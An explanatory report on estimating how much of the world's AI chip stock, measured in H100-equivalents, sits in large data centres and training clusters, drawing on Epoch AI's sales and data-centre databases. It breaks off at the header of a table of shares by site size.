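# How much of the world's AI chip stock already sits in frontier-scale clusters

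## What the question asks and why it matters

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are the processors that run modern AI systems. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Buyers have put some of these chips in campuses that draw as much electricity as a city, and others in ordinary data centres, a few racks at a time. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips working on one job over a fast network, so the total number of chips in the world doesn't directly show how large a model anyone could train. Working that out also requires knowing where the chips are, how their owners have connected them and who controls them.

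### Training and inference

An accelerator does many simple calculations at once. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, consist largely of multiplications between big tables of numbers, and *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* describes accelerators as hardware specialised for that operation. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Their speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a multiplication or an addition.

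Training produces a model. The chips run the model over huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations, which a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to perform. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need about 8,000 years at its rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A hundred thousand H100s, roughly the number Epoch AI says xAI used, would need a month at that speed. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of the rated speed.

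Training one model on 100,000 chips requires them to keep exchanging results, because otherwise they would train thousands of slightly different models. In each step of a training run, the chips split a batch of data, and each calculates how the parameters should change to improve the model's performance on its portion. The chips then combine these changes into a single update, and the next step starts from the updated parameters.

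Large models create a second kind of traffic because they don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 13 chips. These chips must pass intermediate results to one another within every step. Each chip has to wait for the others, so a slow connection leaves the whole group idle. Operators therefore pack the chips tightly. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 Blackwell GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts.

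Inference needs far less coordination than training. One user's request does not depend on another's, so a rack that holds a complete copy of a model can mostly work independently of other racks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* considers a scenario in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, in racks of 72 connected chips, serve one open model, Kimi K2.6. Distance hardly matters either, because by Epoch AI's estimate a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words. A company whose chips mainly serve users can therefore spread them over many places, wherever it finds power, without paying for a network that spans them all.

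Most accelerators can handle both training and inference, though some are designed more for one than the other. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) classes Google's TPU v5e as a small, cheap inference chip and its contemporary, the v5p, as a training chip with more memory. But chips in training clusters differ from chips that answer questions mainly in where they are and how they are wired.

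### Counting in H100-equivalents

Adding up chips of different ages and makes gives a nearly meaningless total, because their speeds differ so much. Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, uses Google's TPUv7 as its example of converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e). A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The same database rates the old TPU v3 at 0.06 H100e, so a million of those count as about 60,000 H100e. Counting the two kinds of TPU as equal would therefore produce an error of nearly a factor of 40.

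"Dense" in the formula means that the speed is measured without sparsity, a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia normally quotes speeds with sparsity, which doubles the headline number. Most AI work cannot use this mode, so Epoch AI halves the quoted figure. The formula uses 8-bit numbers because most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, to the best of the group's knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database.

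Epoch AI calls the result an imperfect proxy. It is based on the chip's specified performance, which a chip can fall short of when it doesn't get data fast enough. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its own memory, as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Dividing 1,979 trillion operations per second by that rate shows that the chip has to perform about 590 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Engineers call this comparison a roofline model, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends it for judging how well a chip suits a task.

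Training usually does enough computation per byte fetched to keep the chip fully busy, because the chip applies each parameter to thousands of pieces of data. Inference often doesn't. To write the next fragment of an answer, the chip fetches each one-byte parameter and performs only about two operations with it for each request, a multiplication and an addition. It would have to serve around 300 requests at once to stay fully busy, and it may not have enough memory to keep track of that many.

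Two chips with the same H100e can therefore perform quite differently. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has the same arithmetic speed, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second. It can work about 1.4 times as fast as the H100 when bandwidth is the bottleneck, yet each chip counts as one H100e. You and colleagues do not separate the two in their sales figures. Amazon's Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's operations per second and a similar amount of memory, so the H100e conversion probably understates its usefulness for work that depends on memory.

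For inference, this matters enough that researchers have looked for other measures. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled how arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives) constrain the speed and cost of serving a model. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that includes memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to the chip sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference (models carrying out long tasks rather than giving single answers) grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. H100e is better suited to questions about training, which depends more on arithmetic.

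Software is the remaining gap, and it may be the most awkward one for training. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* notes that Amazon and Google design their chips together with the compiler, the runtime software and the connections between chips. Code that runs well on one family of chips needs rework before it runs well on another. A million H100e of TPUs and a million H100e of Nvidia chips add up to two million on paper, but a single training run is more likely to use one or the other than to combine them.

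### If the supply of new chips stopped

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but rely on one company, TSMC, to manufacture them, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. The German broadcaster DW reports that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced AI chips and describes the island as a chokepoint for the world economy. China claims Taiwan as its territory. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most of the world's supply of accelerators at once.

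Other manufacturers would struggle to fill the gap soon, mainly because they would have to produce enough chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did, which shows that the skill exists elsewhere, though those chips were for a laptop and a phone. TSMC held 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported from figures by the analysts TrendForce, and demand already filled its advanced 3- and 5-nanometre lines. A new plant would also have to wait for lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and for high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three suppliers.

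"Cutoff" is best read as a fall in supply to a small fraction of its present level. Supply would not fall to zero, because Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up about 6% of the accelerators shipped in 2025, come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain, and TSMC is investing heavily in plants in Arizona.

Where existing chips are matters little while new ones keep arriving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly five-sixths of the stock is less than two years old. A developer who wants a bigger cluster builds a new site and fills it with new chips.

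After a cutoff, developers could still train for longer or find more efficient methods, but a cluster could add chips only by taking them from elsewhere in the existing stock. That stock would also shrink as chips wear out. The typical life of an Nvidia chip is probably three to six years, according to You and colleagues. How much the largest training run could grow would depend on how much of the stock the largest clusters already hold. If they hold most of it, they are near their limit, but if they hold a tenth, there is room for a good deal of growth, provided that someone can put the rest to use.

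### Four quantities inside one another

"The share of chips in big clusters" can mean several things, depending on which chips are counted. The widest count is the installed stock, all the accelerators running in data centres at a given date. A narrower count includes only the chips at large sites, where a site is one building or a group of nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or facility operator. A third includes only the chips at a large site that belong to a cluster, a group on one network fast enough for a single training run (how fast that is depends on the layer of the network). The narrowest includes only the chips that one decision-maker is free to assign to one run, which may be only some of those in the cluster.

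A hypothetical world with 100 identical chips shows how much the number of chips at large sites can differ from the number on one network or the number an owner can use. In this example, a large site is one with at least ten chips. Site A has 25 and site B has 15, so large sites hold 40 in total. The other 60 are in small data centres with a handful each. At site A, one fast network connects 18 chips, while the other 7 are in an older hall and serve users from unconnected racks. The owner of site A has rented 6 of the 18 connected chips to another company on a long contract, which leaves 12 for its own use.

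| What one counts | Which chips qualify | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| All installed chips | Every chip in the world | 100% |
| Chips in large sites | Sites A and B | 40% |
| Chips on one training network | The fast network at site A | 18% |
| Chips one decision-maker could assign to one run | That network, less the rented chips | 12% |

A newspaper reader could mistake the 40% figure for the size of the largest possible training run, which is less than a third of that.

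The evidence also gets weaker as the question narrows from sites to shared networks to the developers using them. Epoch AI finds large sites in satellite images and building permits, because the cooling equipment is outdoors and visible, but the images don't show which halls share a network. Contracts are even harder to trace. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore treats the computing power a developer uses separately from what it owns.

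Some of the shares also depend on the definitions. If the minimum for a large site rises from ten chips to twenty, site B no longer counts and the 40% becomes 25%. If site B had its own fast network with 12 chips on it, 30% of the stock would be in clusters of ten or more. But the two networks don't connect, so the largest would still have 18 chips, and the largest run would still use 12 because 6 of those 18 are rented out.

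The last two shares depend on the owners' current arrangements. A government with emergency powers could cancel the rental contract and raise the 12 to 18. Building a fast enough link between the two sites, or moving the chips from B to A by lorry, could raise it further, as could buying chips from the small data centres. The limit is 100, which nobody would reach in practice.

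## How many accelerators are installed

No company or government publishes a count of the world's AI accelerators. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides the best estimate, based on company accounts, of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025. Extending that figure at the recent growth rate gives roughly 39 million by the end of September 2026. Probably a fifth to a third of those chips were not running yet, because installation takes months and so much of the stock is new.

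The total is a sum of separate estimates, one for each chip designer, and their quality varies a lot.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia doesn't regularly report how many chips it sells, but every quarter it reports what it earns from computing hardware for data centres. That came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly on the basis of remarks in Nvidia's earnings calls, and then divides by price:

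chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price of that model

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation. Epoch AI puts the price of the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, at $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion buys roughly 300,000 chips, or about 750,000 H100e. The low end of the price range would give 333,000 chips, and the high end 262,000.

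Price is the weaker input because large buyers negotiate discounts and Nvidia's revenue per GPU includes a varying amount of other hardware. Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers. A server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone, according to one cost breakdown. But most buyers get their servers from firms such as Dell and Supermicro, so the average mark-up in Nvidia's own revenue is probably much smaller.

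Nvidia's shipment figures are a good check on Epoch AI's model. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The differences nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but not in H100e, because a Blackwell counts for about 2.5 Hoppers. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model understates Nvidia's total by a little under a million H100e.

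AMD's accounts are less helpful because they combine revenue from Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors in one line. AMD said that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI starts from that figure, estimates Instinct's share of the line in each quarter, and divides the resulting revenue by chip prices, such as $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X. A large error here would have a limited effect on the total, because AMD's chips made up only about 1 million H100e of the stock in September 2025.

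### Google's TPUs

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Google's spending is therefore included in Broadcom's revenue and not reported separately. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Its executives said custom accelerators make up roughly 65% of its AI chip revenue, which implies about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google.

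TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates each model's price by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit, a TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make sells for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate of the TPUv7's price is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's median.

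The mix of chip models matters even more. In January 2026, after talking to experts, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to new TPU generations faster than Epoch had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by about 5% but its estimate of their computing capacity by 36%. A TPU v6e costs about one and a half times as much as the older v5e and performs nearly five times as many operations, so a dollar spent on the v6e buys about three times as many H100e.

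The method is getting harder to apply. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive told analysts in September 2026 that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all growing. Broadcom also expected $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in the next quarter, more than it earned from AI chips in all of its 2025 financial year. Small errors in dividing that revenue among customers now assign many chips to the wrong customer.

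### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated total shipments of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at about 2.5 million and said in its data table that it was "relatively confident" the true number was above 2 million. The evidence came mainly from Project Rainier, the campuses in Indiana and Mississippi that house Trainium chips for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that these campuses held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025.

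Estimating the world total from there requires guessing both the share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips that sat at Rainier (70% to 85%) and the share of all Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used (60% to 90%). A later version of this calculation gave a central estimate of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI adopted that number, lowering its earlier estimate by 1.1 million. This reduced the world total in H100 equivalents by only about 4%, because each Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100. But it made Amazon's chips appear much more concentrated. If the estimate for Rainier is right, the Rainier campuses held about 70% of all Trainium2 chips, up from the 40% implied by the old total.

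For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, who disagree. It estimates about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China. That is plausible, but Epoch AI's interval doesn't allow for the department being right. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reports its unit sales. It sold roughly 110,000 data-centre chips in 2025, or less than 30,000 H100e.

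### The total and its growth

In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Some intervals are much narrower, such as 461,000 to 638,000 chips for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025. Others are wider, such as 24,000 to 78,000 for the new TPUv7 in the same quarter. The interval on the world total should be narrower than a factor of two because independent errors partly cancel when estimates are added, although an error in a price used for every quarter would not cancel.

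Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first published total, "more than 15 million" H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this total to 8 January 2026, but the data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October 2025. The later figure of 20 million includes the rest of 2025. By the end of that year, the stock had roughly tripled in twelve months, from a little under 7 million.

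Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

That rate is enough to roughly estimate the total for 2026. The stock grew by about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, from about 16 million to 20 million. At 2.5-fold growth a year, each quarter adds about 1.26 times as much as the one before.

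| Quarter | Added (million H100e) | Total sold by the end of the quarter (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (Epoch AI, rounded) | 4 | 20 |
| Q1 2026 (derived) | 5 | 25 |
| Q2 2026 (derived) | 6.3 | 31 |
| Q3 2026 (derived) | 8 | 39 |

The 39 million figure is a rough derived estimate. The 16 and 20 million are both rounded, so the true addition in late 2025 could be anywhere from 3 to 5 million, and the result anywhere from about 34 to 45 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates the latest sales data update to 24 November 2026, and revisions to older quarters would also shift the starting point.

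Other figures are compatible with it. Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would put the total near 42 million if that year ended in September 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 million for the same quarter of 2025, so TPU shipments also grew about 2.5 times.

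Growth could fall below or rise above the trend. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026, and rapid early sales of Rubin would push later quarters above the trend.

These totals are in H100 equivalents (H100e), not chips. The two counts are easy to confuse because both happened to be near 20 million in late 2025, but the ratio between them changes with the mix of chips sold. The average chip sold in early 2024 was worth about half an H100, since many were small TPUs or the weakened H20s that Nvidia made for China. By the third quarter of 2025, the average was about one and a half.

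According to Epoch AI's January 2026 figures, Google had received about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips and Nvidia had sold about 2.3 million Blackwells by September 2025. The TPUs add up to less than 0.5 million H100e, while the Blackwells add up to 5.7 million. Since then, the world's total number of chips and its total in H100e have been diverging. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100e each. If all the chips sold in 2026 averaged two, the 19 million H100e added by September of that year would be fewer than 10 million chips, and the world would have about 30 million accelerators rather than 39 million.

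### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI thinks chips from the designers it does not track make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because a company on the scale of AMD would be hard to miss. Meta is the largest of these designers by known chip count. It said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft designs the Maia chip, and the start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell specialised designs. Intel's Gaudi3 is about equal to an H100 by its specifications. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, and then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory.

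The 10% figure may need revisiting. Epoch AI left Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, out of its 2025 total for lack of evidence. OpenAI, whose demand for computing power is among the largest, now designs chips too, and Broadcom began shipping the first one in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

The series also starts late, in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei, but rapid growth makes the missing years a small part of the total. The count excludes gaming GPUs, few of which would be useful in a large training run, and finished chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered, which someone could still install after a cutoff. The world total does include smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia recorded their sale to the first buyer, but their location is unknown.

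Few people outside Epoch AI have estimated the whole stock. In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson expects world AI chip capacity to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI's figures give about sevenfold growth if extended to the end of 2026 at the same pace. The agreement is mildly reassuring at best, because Alderson calls the calculation "napkin math" and assumes a very aggressive increase in TPU production.

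Estimates for single designers are more informative. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI's revised figure for 2025 is also 1.1 million. The bank made its forecast before most of the chips existed, but it was closer to that figure than the estimate made from satellite images after the chips had arrived. The research firm Omdia counted 1.3 million Amazon chips of all kinds in 2024, the top of Epoch AI's range of 0.5 to 1.3 million. That range is wide mostly because the number of older, less powerful chips is uncertain, and those chips hardly affect the total in H100e.

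### Sold, delivered and running

A chip can go unused for months after it is sold. Nvidia may record a sale when a GPU goes to a server maker, which still has to build it into a machine and ship that to a data centre. Technicians there connect the power, cooling and network and test the system. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut that to weeks, but this did not shorten the time the chips spent with server makers.

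Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but with the evidence available it can't count every designer's chips at the same stage. The Nvidia figures are based on recorded sales, and the TPU figures are based on production at Broadcom. Amazon's term "landed" could mean either delivered or running.

Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of chips in operation from its own data on earlier sales. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, which is the number sold by the end of September. A two-quarter lag lowers the estimate to about 12 million. Epoch AI uses the one-quarter lag as its reference case, while its work on AI chip users assumes a lag of several months for Nvidia chips.

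Because sales are growing quickly, a six-month lag between sale and operation means that 40% of the chips sold are not yet running. In the derived figures for the end of September 2026, 39 million H100e have been sold. About 31 million of them are running if the lag is one quarter, and about 25 million if it is two. Any share of the stock depends on which of these totals is the denominator.

On the same figures, between 8 and 14 million H100e of chips had been sold but were not yet working in September 2026. Even if factories then stopped shipping chips, the running stock could still grow by a quarter to a half over some months, provided that the data centres and their power supplies were ready.

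### Failure and retirement

The sales totals count every chip sold since the series began, including those that have since failed or been retired. Epoch AI calls the effect negligible because sales grow far faster than chips wear out. In 2025 it estimated the loss at about 7%, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions. Those losses would reduce 39 million H100e to about 36 million, or to as few as 28 million.

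Growth hides how fast chips may be failing, because most of them have had little time to fail. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that every chip runs the same risk of failure at every moment, at a yearly rate f, and that sales grow at a continuous yearly rate g. Then the share of all chips ever sold that no longer work settles at

lost share = f ÷ (f + g)

For growth of 2.5-fold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92. With a lost share of 7%, f is about 0.07, so just under 7% of working chips fail each year. With a lost share of 27%, f is about 0.34, so 29% fail each year.

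If sales stop, g no longer matters and the stock shrinks at the rate f. After three years it would be 19% smaller in the first case and 64% smaller in the second. Uncertainty about f barely matters today, but f would then determine whether most of the world's AI computing power survived.

Chips may also wear out with age rather than fail at random, in which case losses would come later and closer together. At 2.5-fold growth, 60% of the stock is less than a year old when sales stop. If every chip lasted exactly four years, about 6% of the stock would be gone one year after the cutoff and 16% after two. The youngest 60% would fail during the fourth year after the cutoff.

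Owners would also keep old chips running for longer. Many retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, and that reason disappears when there are no newer ones to buy. Repairs would be difficult because replacement GPUs and memory come from the same factories as new chips, so operators would have to take spares from machines they already own.

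## The share in large data centres, by size threshold

Epoch AI estimates that its database of AI data centres covered 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads.

The 46% covers sites of very different sizes, including one with about 12,000 chips and campuses of more than a million H100e, so the share in frontier-scale sites is lower. The share falls quickly as the minimum size rises. In September 2026, sites of at least 100,000 H100e held roughly 40% of the running stock, and sites of at least 500,000 held roughly 15%. In early December, the five largest sites held about 13%, and the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, held about 4%.

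If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, the sales trend implies that about 37 million H100e were running in early December. The listed sites would hold 46% of that, or about 17 million. The interval for this share runs from 30% to 79%, so it is unclear whether the listed sites hold most of the world's AI chip capacity.

### From cooling fans to chips

The database's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and older lists of clusters, and sometimes by accident. While examining Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings, which looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

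The next step is to estimate power from the outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. IT power then follows from

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The building's permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW at the industry's standard ratios.

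Permits also help where the images are ambiguous. Backup diesel generators need air-quality permits, and the applications list their number and size and sometimes include blueprints. Generator capacity often matches a site's peak load but increasingly falls short of it at the largest sites, so the researchers compare several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

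The last step turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment that run alongside the accelerators. For example, Meta's campus in Kuna, Idaho, has 152 MW of IT power in the 4 September 2026 version of the database, which the visualisation group Globaia (2026) republished. An Nvidia B300 and its share of the other equipment take about 2.2 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 68,600 of them. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, which makes 173,000 H100e in total.

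Companies usually don't disclose which chips a building contains, so in most cases Epoch AI infers the type from the owner and the opening date. It uses its own estimates of who bought which chips and assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use. For example, it assigns a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7 chips to a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025.

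This inference can matter more than the measurement of power. Dividing H100e by IT power for sites with a single type of chip gives very different results:

| Chip | Example | H100e per 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba, Zhangbei | 19,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei, Horinger | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Meta, Hillsboro | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon, Madison County | 75,000 |
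| Nvidia B300 | Meta, Kuna | 114,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | Anthropic, Barber Lake (planned) | 139,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | OpenAI, Lordstown (planned) | 255,000 |

A ranking by power differs from a ranking by computing capacity. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about a fifth of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site fell from 130,000 H100e in June 2026 to 32,000 in September. The September figure assumes the site uses Nvidia's weakened H20s.

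### How far off the estimates could be

In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's power estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model partly on the same references, so the close match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

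Misidentifying the cooling equipment can produce a much larger error. The researchers first took the units at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled.

All of these checks concern power. Getting the chip type wrong adds further error, which doesn't average out over the 99 sites because it can affect every site of one owner in the same direction. For example, between the June and September versions of the database, the estimates for ten Google campuses as of 31 March 2026 rose 56%, from 0.87 million to 1.36 million H100e.

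Using ownership data to infer chip types is also partly circular, because Epoch AI estimates xAI's holdings from xAI's data centres, and Amazon's partly from Amazon's data centres. To avoid this, it infers chip types only from the parts of the ownership data that have an independent basis. Errors in the sales data can still affect both sides of the coverage ratio. If the sales data overstate how many of its newest TPUs Google received, the estimates for Google's sites and for the world total are both too high, but the ratio between them changes less than either.

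Opening dates are another source of error. To judge whether a building is running, the researchers look for steam above cooling towers, full car parks and the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. These signs can conflict with what companies announce. At Lake Mariner in New York State, the database lists one building as running from 31 March 2026, based on the operator's schedule, but a drone video from 8 May showed its fans standing still.

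A wrong start date for a large building visibly changes the world total. Google has been converting a warehouse in Pryor, Oklahoma, into a data centre. In late May 2026 three of its cooling towers still appeared to be missing, so the researchers allowed three more months and counted the building as running from 24 August. Including it from that estimated date added 610,000 H100e, about 2% of the world's running stock.

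### Why coverage tripled in thirteen months

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) presented the first version of the database, which had 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that customers had received, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. Coverage for the end of March 2026 was about a quarter, judging by the site table Epoch AI published in June. It reached 44% with 86 sites in September, and 46% with 99 sites in December.

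Much of the rise in the series came from the researchers finding more sites, rather than from chips moving into large data centres. Comparing two versions of the database for the same day separates the two effects. For 31 March 2026, the June version totals 4.94 million H100e, excluding a stray row named "TEST for cooling quantities" that duplicates Google's Omaha site. About 20 million H100e were running at the time, so the share is 25%. The September version gives about 7.15 million H100e for the same day, or 36%, if the largest campuses, such as Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana, keep their June values.

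The September version adds 2.2 million H100e to the earlier count, though no chips moved between the two. Eighteen newly listed sites account for 1.8 million of the increase, and revised estimates for known sites account for the rest. The first figure of 15% was also too low because of missing sites and low estimates. In the September version, the tracked sites held about 5.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 35% of the 16 million then running.

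With the September list of sites, the share was about 35% at the end of 2025, 36% at the end of March and 44% in September. Some of the rise after March may be real. Tracked capacity almost doubled between the end of March and 1 September, to 13.9 million H100e. That increase would be 60% to 75% of all the capacity that started running in those months. Several very large buildings opened in that period, including the first phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin, with about 450,000 H100e.

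But the database probably misses more of the older stock than of the new, because it mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and because construction work draws attention to new sites. Some of the summer's opening dates, including Pryor's, are also estimates. New chips are probably going to large sites more often than old ones did, but the coverage series can't show how much more often.

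### What the database misses

Some of the 54% that the database doesn't cover may also be in large data centres, because some large sites were missing from it until recently and others may still be. QTS, a company that builds and leases data centres, has a campus near Richmond, Virginia, which Globaia's copy lists with 243,000 H100e from November 2025. That would have made it one of the ten largest sites in the world in March 2026, yet the June table doesn't include it.

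The very largest sites are less likely to be missing. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI says it believes the data include most of the sites that have held or will hold the size record between 2024 and 2028. The search results support this, since the eighteen sites that the researchers added between June and September each had between 11,000 and 243,000 H100e in March, when the record was 690,000.

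Smaller sites are harder to find because news reports and older lists may never mention them. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings are especially hard to spot because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Coverage is also uneven between countries, with most listed sites in the United States, though the researchers accept smaller ones elsewhere to make the list more balanced.

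Some of the listed sites also contain a lot of non-AI equipment. The database attributes only 44% of the IT power at Amazon's New Albany campuses to leading AI chips. The researchers inferred that share from the kinds of computers Amazon rents out in the region, and the estimate of 201,000 H100e there depends directly on it.

### The share at each minimum size

The table below gives the share of the running stock at tracked sites at or above each size threshold, again with a one-quarter lag. The first two columns of results both describe 31 March 2026, one using the June version of the database and the other using the September version.

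| Minimum size (H100e) | 31 March 2026, June version | 31 March 2026, September version | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
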